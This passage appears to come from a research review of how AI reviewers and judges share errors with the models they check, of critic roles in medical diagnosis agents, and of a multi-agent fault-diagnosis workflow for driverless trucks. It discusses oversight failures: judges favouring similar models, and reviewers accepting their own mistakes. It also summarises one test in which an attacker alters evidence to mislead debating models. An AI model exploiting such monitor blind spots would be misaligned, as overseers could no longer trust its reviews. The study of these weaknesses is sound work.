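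Shared errors also distort a model's judgement of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. This judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it made the same mistake, and it marks a right answer as wrong when it got the question wrong itself. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, another model gets 60 right, and they are both right on 55. They are then both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the other model's answers as correct, four more than it actually got right.

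In the data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate models. These simulated judges only compare answers, whereas a real reviewer can read the reasoning and may be persuaded by it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that read other models' written answers. The researchers measured similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance, counting different wrong answers as disagreement. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although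 Llama scored ten points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If that trend continues, agents will make fewer errors, but a reviewer of similar ability will be more likely to share the ones that remain.

### Hard questions or shared training

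Models may fail on the same question because it is hard or has a tempting wrong answer, rather than because their training was similar. Many people gave the wrong answer 3 to the rolling-circle puzzle without learning it from each other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are more tempting than others.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. They used these estimates to predict each result, then looked for correlations between the language models' prediction errors. On Helm, the excess correlation shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs. On Hugging Face, some excess correlation remained, and it appeared to be related to the models'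 developers and families.

Jo and colleagues' method can also hide shared blind spots, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model lacks knowledge of a subject, questions about it will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other developers, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's models missed.

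Other ways of measuring difficulty leave more of the correlation unexplained. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people and attributed only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI to it, but a question that people find easy may still be hard for models. For a given reviewer, the cause of the correlation doesn't change how many errors get through, but it affects whether a model with different training would catch more of them.

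### Whether a different developer helps

If shared training were the main cause, the errors of a reviewer from another developer, such as GitHub's Rubber Duck, should be less correlated with the first model's. Kim and colleagues' results on companies support this, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found no such advantage among leading models. Six of these models judged 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes.

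These findings do not directly conflict, because the two studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues ask whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Hossain and colleagues ask whether judges are wrong on the same items. Their task has only two options, so any two judges that are wrong on an item must give the same answer. Models from one company could be more likely to choose the same wrong answer when they are wrong, without being wrong on the same items more often.

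The samples also differ. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models, many built on the same open models. In the later study, only Google supplied more than one leading model, and each judge made about 44 errors on average, too few to rule out a small advantage for mixing providers. In both studies, though, accurate models from different companies shared many errors.

Other panels also give mixed results. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a much larger family effect among 21 judges that checked product labels for online shops.

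| Study | Same family or provider | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The *SynthAVE* judges differed in prompt as well as model, so some same-family pairs may be one model with two prompts. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge, so a panel can be useful even when its effective sample size is low. In Kohli's panel, only two of the 36 pairs came from the same family, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

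In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than the others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports that judges from different families did not make independent errors when they all used the same prompt.

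The case for a different model is stronger when the reviewer checks a finished solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Reviewers from other families helped more, but the benefit shrank as the reviewer's own answers became more similar to the solver's. Models from different companies can still make the same errors, so a developer should compare their answers.

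*Verification Mirage* (2026) had models review answers to questions about medical images without telling them who had written each answer. Every reviewer was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how readily others accepted each model's errors. A fresh context would not remove this effect, because it occurred even when authorship was hidden.

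On Song's planted errors, reviewers from two model families overlapped partly in what they found and missed. In one run on the 150 errors, a fresh Claude reviewer found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 errors in common and missed 65 in common. If their detections had been independent, they would have shared about 24 finds and 54 misses. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Claude missed.

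Even a reviewer that uses a different kind of model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Language models repeated 96% of the wrong judgements in which Jev was most confident, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may have occurred because the human raters followed conventions that the instructions left out, so Jev and the language models lacked the same information.

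### From correlation to missed errors

A correlation between judges can be converted into a miss rate for a single reviewer. Suppose an agent and a reviewer each answer the same yes-or-no question, the reviewer rejects the agent's answer whenever its own differs, and both are wrong with probability e. If the correlation between their errors is r, the probability that both are wrong is e² + re(1 − e). Dividing by e gives the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer misses:

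miss rate = e + r(1 − e)

If an agent is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, e is 0.2. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the agent's, the reviewer misses 20% of the agent's errors and lets 4 through. At Kohli's correlation of 0.44, it misses about 55% and lets 11 through. A miss rate of 80%, as in the opening example, would need a correlation of 0.75, which is higher than the correlation between any two judges in Kohli's panel.

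A weaker reviewer's errors may be more independent, but it may also reject more correct work. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of small open-weight ones. On the same 400 pairs, the leading models were wrong on 11% on average and the small ones on 34%. The table applies these averages to a leading model that judges 1,000 pairs and makes 110 errors, using the general form of the calculation, which allows for unequal error rates.

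| Reviewer | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another provider | 53 of 110 | 57 of 890 |
| Small open-weight model | 48 of 110 | 292 of 890 |

The weaker reviewer catches slightly more errors, but it falsely rejects about five times as many correct answers. Panels involve a similar trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues combined all six leading models with five small ones, the eleven judges were worth 3.83 votes, compared with 1.41 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. But the three-model panel was more accurate on RewardBench, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. On a set of safety judgements, where the leading models were not much better than the small ones, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

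An average correlation across all judges can also hide a small group that fails together. In the original RewardBench data, the majority vote of ten open-weight judges was wrong on 319 pairs. Removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors would have corrected 104 of those decisions.

### Agents that can gather evidence

Most of these studies use short items, and each judge gets the same text and answers from what it already knows. An agent's reviewer might overcome a shared gap in knowledge by looking for new evidence.

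*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested whether trusted references reduce the mistakes that reviewers share. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models from different families whether each statement was correct. Without references, all three models accepted the same false statement more often than independent judges would, 3 times as often for wrong numbers and 18 times as often for wrong names. With references, the three models never all accepted the same false statement.

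This was a best case, because the judges were given reliable and relevant references, whereas an agent investigating a fault must find the relevant evidence itself. With references from an ordinary text search, the judges still accepted fewer false statements than before, but they also rejected more true ones.

A study of coding agents gives a less direct comparison. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program. This time, coding agents built on different models wrote the program in three languages, and the 48 versions that passed an initial screen were each run on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. The researchers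 traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous.

Voting still reduced failures: a single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. Each program was right more than 99.9% of the time, so two correct programs could usually outvote a faulty one. With fixation, however, most of the agents may start with the same wrong explanation, and a majority vote could then select it.

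These agents wrote separate programs from the same document and did not review each other's work. Two agents diagnosing a live fault could diverge more, since each chooses what to inspect. They could also both read the memory alert first and search only for evidence that fits it. A developer can't predict which will happen from error correlations measured on short questions.

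## Critics assigned to challenge the leading medical diagnosis

A reviewer that shares an agent's blind spots may see no reason to question its conclusion. Some designers of medical systems therefore include a role, often called a devil's advocate, with instructions to argue against the leading diagnosis. The role is meant to counter anchoring, a well-known error among doctors.

Recent models also anchor on early diagnoses. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, anchoring rates on clinical cases ranged from 6.9% to 26.4% across models, and GPT-5.1 had the highest rate. In one case, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 settled on a neurological explanation and then explained away a contradictory finding about the patient's circulation.

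### Teams of GPT-4 agents

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the idea. The researchers gave teams of GPT-4 Turbo agents 16 cases that doctors had first misdiagnosed. Fifteen came from published reports whose authors blamed cognitive bias, and one from a critical care doctor's own experience. The agents received only the information available up to the first diagnosis.

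Every team had three roles:

- A junior doctor gave the first diagnosis and, after the discussion, the final one. Its instructions gave it a tendency to make quick assumptions but also a willingness to accept feedback.
- A second junior doctor acted as devil's advocate, pointing out inconsistencies and arguing for alternatives.
- A recorder summarised the discussion.

One team had only these roles, another added a specialist, and a third added a senior doctor who looked for cognitive biases in the first diagnosis. Each team worked through every case five times. Three human doctors also gave a leading diagnosis and two alternatives for each case.

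| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| Four agents, with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Four agents, with a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Human doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

In one case, a young woman had sharp chest pain on her left side, and her chest X-ray report described nothing abnormal. The first agent diagnosed a blood clot in the lung. After discussion, the team with the senior doctor reached the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung, in all five runs.

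The table's first column counts a single answer, while the second accepts either of the agents' two final answers and apparently any of the doctors' three. The doctors' score rose by 21 points with no critic involved, so some of the agents' improvement probably also came from having another guess. An earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024), reports both measures for the team with the senior doctor. The team's two final answers included the right one in 64 of 80 runs. Its top answer alone was right in 57 runs according to the published total, or 52 according to the case-by-case counts.

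Ke and colleagues found that this team did significantly better than the doctors (p = 0.002), but their test treated all 80 runs as independent. In the earlier version, the five runs were either all right or all wrong in 15 of the 16 cases. The 80 runs therefore provide little more information than 16 would, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

### When every first answer is wrong

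The cases can't show whether the critics do harm, because the teams never started with a correct diagnosis. A critic that objected to everything would not be penalized for false rejections.

Suppose a clinic's first diagnoses are right 90% of the time and a team corrects 76% of the wrong ones. The clinic gains 7.6 correct diagnoses per 100 patients, but it loses that entire gain if the team also makes about 8% of the correct diagnoses wrong. This experiment gives no estimate of that rate.

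The score of zero is also partly due to the first agent's scripted role, which encouraged it to be hasty. The cases were not impossible, since human doctors got 27% of the first diagnoses right, and GPT-4 Turbo might have solved many of them alone with an ordinary prompt. *Advantages and Inconveniences of a Multi-Agent Large Language Model System* (Bousquet and Beltramin, 2025) asked for a comparison with a single model to find out whether the advantage over doctors came from having several agents.

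The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the devil's advocate, since all three teams had one. The team with a senior doctor looking for biases solved six more runs than the team with a specialist, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model may have recalled some of the answers from its training data, which ran to April 2023, when most of the reports had already appeared. Ke and colleagues included the unpublished case for this reason, and in the earlier version the agents solved it in all five runs. However, three of the published reports have issue dates in May or June 2023, and the agents' top answer was right in only 4 of 15 runs on those cases, compared with 48 of 65 on the rest. Three cases are too few to establish that memory helped, and those reports may have appeared online earlier.

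It is therefore hard to say that a fixation was broken. The first agent was told to make a hasty guess and to accept feedback. It made the guess and then changed its answer. No new evidence arrived during the discussion, so the agent had not defended its guess against any.

That limit also affects what a critic can achieve. The earlier version's team never solved a case in which doctors had mistaken tuberculosis for heart failure. The doctors learned only later that the patient was taking infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The agents may not have had this clue, and a critic that could only talk had no way to ask for it.

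### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, can ask for more evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. A separate model, the gatekeeper, had the full case and revealed a finding only when MAI-DxO asked about it or ordered the relevant test.

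In each round, the panel works as follows:

1. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each new finding.
2. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them.
3. Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.
4. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
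5. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.
6. The panel then agrees to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues state that a single language model plays all five roles. In their published transcript, the leading diagnoses and the comments from Dr. Test-Chooser, Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship appear together in one message, so the model has the leading diagnosis in its context when it writes the challenge. Dr. Challenger is instructed to oppose that diagnosis, much as the negative debater in Liang and colleagues' experiments was instructed to disagree, but the debater was a separate model instance.

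The table gives results with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model. The costs are estimates for doctors' visits and tests.

| Method | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Human doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The 21 doctors were generalists who worked on only the 56 newest cases, without search engines or other outside resources. Their score is of little use for judging the challenger. The relevant comparison is between the panel and o3 alone. Without a budget, the panel solved about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 did. That difference was not statistically significant, but the saving in cost was. Combining several panels significantly improved accuracy, but it also gave the system several attempts at each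 case.

Models improved by 11 points on average, and weaker models gained more. The simple prompt contained little beyond the format for questions, tests and diagnoses. The panel's prompt added a ranked list of hypotheses, rules for choosing tests, attention to cost and a challenger all at once. Nori and colleagues did not remove one role at a time, so they did not measure the challenger's contribution.

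They did read through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and concluded that the panel often looked for evidence against its own diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to anchor on first impressions. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and reached a wrong diagnosis. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

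But Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning in hospital in the first round. The panel avoided fixation by starting with a wider search, without needing a challenger to change its mind.

The transcript comes closer to showing a change of mind. The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, in a woman with breathlessness and swelling. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement could point to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood-cell disorder that was already second on the list. But it agreed that a cheap blood test for IgG4 should come first. The result was normal, and the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top. The test result seems to have influenced the new ranking more than the objection did.

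o3 alone diagnosed most of these cases correctly, so the panel could have turned many right answers into wrong ones, unlike in the GPT-4 teams' cases. The panel's final score reflects any correct diagnoses it lost, but the paper reports only this net result, not the number lost. Every patient had a real and usually serious illness, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would find disease in healthy people. A challenger that keeps proposing alternatives might often make that mistake.

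*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate, compared with 36% for general practitioners. It also reports that the results depended strongly on the underlying model and that the gains were limited in emergencies. Microsoft plans to test the system in a Boston hospital.

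### Critics on ordinary hospital cases

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tests a medical critic more directly. The agent interviewed a simulated patient, ordered tests and chose a diagnosis. The main test set had 551 hospital cases covering seven conditions, such as appendicitis and pneumonia. The cases were not selected for having a wrong first diagnosis.

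The researchers then added a critic and kept everything else the same. The critic ran on MedGemma, a medical model from a different family than the agent's. It received the agent's list of possible diagnoses and returned weaknesses in the list and any dangerous alternatives. The critic did not improve accuracy, which was 87.1% with it and 88.4% without it, though pneumonia was a partial exception.

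The difference is about seven cases and could be due to chance, but it is far from the improvement we would expect from the GPT-4 teams' results. If the critic had corrected 76% of the wrong diagnoses without changing any correct ones, accuracy would have reached about 97%.

Zhang and colleagues report neither the repair rate nor the damage rate. The agent could also choose whether to consult the critic, and it may not do so when it has high confidence in a wrong diagnosis. The study therefore tested an optional critic, and a compulsory one might do better or worse.

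In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) used 2,000 hospital records to compare a devil's advocate, based on Ke and colleagues' work, with other methods. The models had to pick each patient's diagnoses from a list that also contained wrong ones. The table shows how often they picked exactly the right set.

| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 44.25% | 60.45% | 49.60% |
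| Majority voting | 66.55% | 58.60% | 58.05% |
| Devil's advocate | 57.20% | 47.47% | 65.50% |
| Team of medical specialists | 56.70% | 47.22% | 65.20% |

The devil's advocate improved two models' scores and lowered the third's by 13 points. With Llama, voting did better than the devil's advocate and used about a third as many tokens. The team whose members had fixed medical specialties scored within half a point of the devil's advocate on every model, which suggests that the instruction to disagree added little beyond what another kind of team would provide.

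GPT-OSS-20B's F1 score barely changed (75.8 for the single agent and 75.6 with the critic), even though its share of exact matches fell sharply. The critic may have led the model to add or remove individual diagnoses in sets that were otherwise right.

Other reviewers have helped. Removing the specialist reviewer from *HeartAgent* (2026), a system for heart disease, reduced the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the top three by 4.9% on average. That reviewer contributed specialist knowledge, so the result supports expert review more than opposition for its own sake. By contrast, *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) instructs its "Devil" to rebut the case for every diagnosis as an over-reaction, so it takes the same position whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

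The risk of talking a team out of a correct diagnosis is easiest to see when the team starts out right about as often as wrong. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes such a test, using medical and cybersecurity cases. Three models debated each case after an attacker had altered the evidence to mislead one of them. Debate turned correct team decisions wrong five times as often as it corrected wrong ones, and the error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. These figures imply that debate spoiled about 24% of the correct decisions and corrected about 5% of the wrong ones. The altered evidence makes the test harsher than ordinary practice. The test also measured debate as a whole, so it doesn't show how often an assigned critic would spoil a correct diagnosis.

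The number of people on each side also matters. In *ROUNDS* (2026), models gave a final diagnosis after reading the opinions of five clinicians. On 50 selected cases, Claude Sonnet was right 62% of the time when one clinician supported the correct diagnosis and four opposed it, and 96% of the time when four supported it and one opposed it. A lone challenger may therefore have little influence on a panel that agrees on the wrong diagnosis, even when the challenger is right.

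Some wrong diagnoses also recur when an agent's runs share no history. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent five times per case, starting afresh each time. Doctors examined ten errors from a harder set of published cases, all ones on which the runs largely agreed. In some, the agent had reached a reasonable early diagnosis that later tests overturned. In others, it had settled on a familiar pattern and overlooked the decisive clue. For example, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Restarting the agent would probably have produced the same diagnosis.

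## Fault diagnosis on driverless haul trucks with the reporter's theory kept apart

The medical critics joined a case after another agent had proposed a diagnosis. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless trucks in mines, instead tried to keep a suspected cause from most of the investigating agents from the start. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and reports a test on 12 past incidents.

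The trucks have no driver on board to notice odd behaviour, so engineers must trace every failure to its cause to keep the argument for the trucks' safety valid. An investigation often starts with a recording of several gigabytes and a short ticket that gives an approximate time and sometimes the reporter's suspected cause. An early version of the system used a single agent, which adopted theories from the tickets and settled on the first plausible explanation. Riddell and colleagues had found the same problem in cloud diagnosis.

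### From ticket to ranked hypotheses

The new system, which Seegers and colleagues call a workflow, replaces the single agent with several analysts. All run on the same model, but each has its own session and instructions.

1. A model rewrites the ticket as a neutral list of symptoms. It keeps what the reporter observed and removes the reporter's guess about the cause.
2. Conventional software extracts the relevant data from the recording, and a model condenses it into a timeline of notable events and a snapshot of the truck's state. Every analyst receives these files. Extracting the data once more than halved the cost per incident compared with letting each analyst query the recording.
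3. If the ticket contains a suspected cause, a single analyst called the seed evaluator receives it and looks for evidence against it.
4. The other analysts investigate in parallel without seeing the theory. One traces the code that controls the observed behaviour, one looks for recent changes that could have introduced the fault, and two others, called the structured and creative analysts, apply general methods of fault finding. One such method is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it.
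5. Each analyst states its hypothesis as a single claim that evidence could refute. It must list at least one piece of counter-evidence or state that it found none. It must also check that the cause fits the truck's position and the order of events, for example that an obstacle was within range of the sensors.
6. A final stage merges matching hypotheses and ranks them. A hypothesis ranks higher if several analysts reached it independently, and lower if it conflicts with the physical record.

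In the online shop's case, the ticket might read "Payments stopped at midnight because the service ran out of memory." The neutral version would keep only the time and the failed payments. One analyst would test the memory theory, while the others would start from the symptoms and might find the failed database connections first.

The separation depends on the model that rewrites the ticket. Seegers and colleagues warn that a theory phrased as an observation could pass through unchanged. For example, "The service ran out of memory at 00:06" sounds like a fact, although the monitor had recorded only high memory use. The rewriting can also remove useful evidence, because an observation that prompted a wrong theory may help find the right one.

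### Results on 12 incidents

The researchers chose the 12 incidents for variety, and engineers had already fixed the fault behind each one. The agents received a copy of the code from just before each fix. The researchers compared the workflow with a single agent that had the same model (Claude Sonnet 5), tools, background files and code, but also received the reporter's theory with the rest of the ticket. Each system gave three ranked hypotheses and named the suspected faulty code.

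The table counts the incidents in which a system identified code that the real fix changed. A module contains files, and a function is a small section of a file.

| Location found | Workflow, any of three | Single agent, any of three | Workflow, first hypothesis | Single agent, first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| File | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Function | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

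The workflow did better in every row, but the samples are tiny. It leads 10 to 8 on files because it alone found the file in three incidents and the single agent alone found it in one. If each of those four incidents had been equally likely to favour either system, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. Repeating the runs could also change the count, as it did for the debugging agents that Jiang and colleagues tested.

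Because an agent can name the right file and still misunderstand the fault, two engineers from the driving-software team compared the workflow's hypotheses with the known fixes. They accepted a hypothesis if an engineer who followed it would have made the fix in the right place. One reviewer accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in 9 incidents, and the other did so in only 4, all among those 9.

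In three incidents, the workflow named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither expert accepted its explanation. In another, both experts accepted an explanation that named none of the code that the fix had changed. That fix had changed 17 files, so comparing file names was a poor test of whether the workflow had diagnosed the fault correctly.

The researchers also asked two models to judge the hypotheses, but this did not settle the experts' disagreement. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted a hypothesis in 5 incidents. Claude Sonnet 5, which had written the hypotheses, accepted one in the same 9 incidents as the more lenient expert, but its scores matched that expert's for only 28% of the hypotheses.

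The experts did not rate the single agent's hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the workflow explains faults better. The comparison between the two systems uses only code locations.

### C02: a theory that misled the single agent

In incident C02, a truck was driving under a reduced speed limit towards a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off. It stopped at the edge, but in some repeat runs it drove onto it. The reporter noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded the speed limit and blamed missing hysteresis in the speed control. Hysteresis means using different thresholds for switching something on and off, so that small changes around one threshold don't switch it repeatedly.

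The reporter was right about the missing hysteresis but wrong about where it was missing. The truck searches for undrivable ground only when its speed is below a threshold. When it briefly exceeded that threshold, the search switched off and the truck no longer detected the edge. The real fix added hysteresis to the switch that controls this search.

All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter in treating the incident as a braking problem, such as weak speed control on a downhill slope. None named the code that the fix changed. The agent could have queried the same recording as the workflow, so it had access to the evidence.

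In the workflow, the neutral description mentioned the brief excess speed but left out the claim about speed control. The structured analyst, which never saw that claim, traced the excess speed to the interrupted search. Both experts and both model judges accepted its hypothesis. Meanwhile, the seed evaluator had judged that the evidence weakened the reporter's theory.

This is the clearest example of anchoring in the study, but it doesn't establish that separating the theory led to the diagnosis. Only the structured analyst found the fault, so other analysts that had not seen the theory missed it too. The workflow also used far more computation than the single agent, and different instructions. To isolate the effect of the theory, the researchers could give the single agent the neutral ticket or put the theory back into the description that all the analysts share, but they report neither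 test.

### C09: a theory worth keeping

C09 had the opposite result. Only the seed evaluator, the one analyst given the reporter's theory, produced the correct hypothesis. Both experts scored that hypothesis 5 out of 5, meaning an engineer who followed it would have written the actual fix. If the workflow had deleted the reporter's theory, it would probably have missed this explanation.

In C09, the single agent, which also had the reporter's theory, named the right file, while the workflow traced the fault to the right function. The workflow cost 13.4 times as much as the single agent on this incident, the largest ratio of the 12.

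A reporter's theory can contain information missing from the recording, since the reporter may have watched the truck or seen a similar fault before. To keep that information available, the workflow gives the theory to one analyst, the seed evaluator. Six of the 12 tickets contained a theory, and in all six the seed evaluator's hypothesis reached the final three. Limiting who saw the theory during the investigation therefore did not keep it out of the result.

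### C07: several analysts reach the same cause

In C07, engineers tested a safeguard against rollovers. They tilted the trailer on a ramp while the truck's dump body was raised, and the truck correctly stopped its task because the angle was too steep. After a remote restart, it finished dumping its load even though the tilt had not changed. The reporter suspected that the fixed unloading spot used in the test was the cause.

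The seed evaluator found the fault while trying to refute the reporter's theory. Restarting the task created a new angle check, which reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out. The timer was meant to stop the check from reacting to momentary readings, but the truck finished dumping before the timer expired. Three analysts that had not seen the theory reached the same explanation, and the merged hypothesis ranked first.

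This is how the design is supposed to work, but the result was less clear than the agreement among four analysts might suggest. The more lenient expert gave the hypothesis 4 out of 5 and accepted it. The stricter expert gave it 3, meaning it named a contributing factor or the right subsystem but not the defect.

This time, the single agent didn't take up the reporter's theory until its third hypothesis. Its first hypothesis named the right function, but attributed the incident to the roll angle limits and left out the restart. A misleading theory in the context doesn't always anchor an agent, and the study has too few such tickets to estimate how often it does.

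### What the ranking rule rewards

In C02, the structured analyst's correct hypothesis ranked third, so an engineer checking the list in order would have investigated two other explanations first. No other analyst had reached it, so the rule favouring independent agreement did not raise its rank. The more lenient expert also accepted the top-ranked explanation, although that explanation named none of the code that the fix changed.

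The correct hypothesis in C09 also came from one analyst, and it came second. Both experts accepted a hypothesis in four incidents, including these two. In the other two, the accepted hypothesis came first and more than one analyst supported it.

Like majority voting, the agreement rule favors a wrong cause when a misleading clue leads most analysts to it, and ranks the lone correct hypothesis lower. Showing the engineer three hypotheses reduces the harm, because the correct one is still visible, but a system that acted automatically on the first hypothesis would act on the wrong cause.

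Seegers and colleagues note that eight of the nine accepted hypotheses they counted had two or more contributors. This is weaker support for the rule than it appears, because they counted only the highest-ranked accepted hypothesis for each incident, and the ranking favours hypotheses with several contributors. In C02, they therefore counted the first hypothesis and left out the structured analyst's. To show that agreement predicts correctness, they would also need the share of rejected hypotheses that had several contributors.

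The more lenient expert accepted the top-ranked hypothesis in 7 of 9 incidents, compared with an average of 4.7 for a random order, so the ranking did contain some information by that expert's judgments. By the stricter expert's judgments, it did no better than a random order.

### Agreement among analysts that share a model

Agreement among several analysts is strong evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose an analyst names the expired certificate 60% of the time when the certificate is at fault, and 30% of the time when something else is. One report naming the certificate then doubles the odds that it is the cause. If three analysts err independently and all name it, the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. If the three always give the same answer, their agreement only doubles the odds, as one report would.

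The Volvo analysts fall between these extremes. They work in separate sessions and can't copy each other, but they share a model, background files and a timeline of events. The software that builds the timeline looks for departures from expected behaviour, so it can leave out a cause that produces no visible anomaly, such as a message that never arrived. If the payment analysts all received a timeline without the failed connections at 00:00, they might all blame memory, and the workflow would count their agreement as independent support.

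Giving one model different instructions removes only part of the overlap in its errors. Among the product-label judges in *SynthAVE*, one model's errors under two prompts had a correlation of 0.53. Three judges with that correlation count as about 1.5 independent votes under the formula Kohli used for effective sample size.

In the same data, a single judge averaged 88.0% accuracy, one model with three prompts 89.9%, and three models with one prompt each 91.8%. Changing the model therefore helped about twice as much as changing the prompt, for the same number of judges. The Volvo analysts may overlap less than the *SynthAVE* judges because they use different methods and choose which code to inspect, whereas the judges all read the same product description.

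A model's sampled answers can also agree with each other and still often be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test on difficult science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its sampled answers agreed.

### What the extra cost paid for

The workflow cost a median of $8.69 per incident, and the single agent cost $0.94. In the median incident, the workflow cost 8.5 times as much. Both sums are small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so the workflow could be worth the higher price for a better diagnosis. But the difference in cost makes it hard to tell whether the gains came from the workflow's design or from the extra computation.

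Volvo could have run the single agent about eight times for the cost of one workflow run. For systems that give free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a comparison with several independent attempts, followed by one model call that reads them all and produces a final answer, using the same total number of tokens. In his audit of published studies, communicating agents beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the single agent could sample several answers.

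Extra computation does not guarantee a better result either. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents with different roles used two to three times as much computation as a single agent, but both scored 0.739.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on questions that require linking several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat the teams. However, they also argue on theoretical grounds that teams should become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly. A misleading theory in a ticket could cause this, since the agent in C02 had the evidence but interpreted it to fit the theory.

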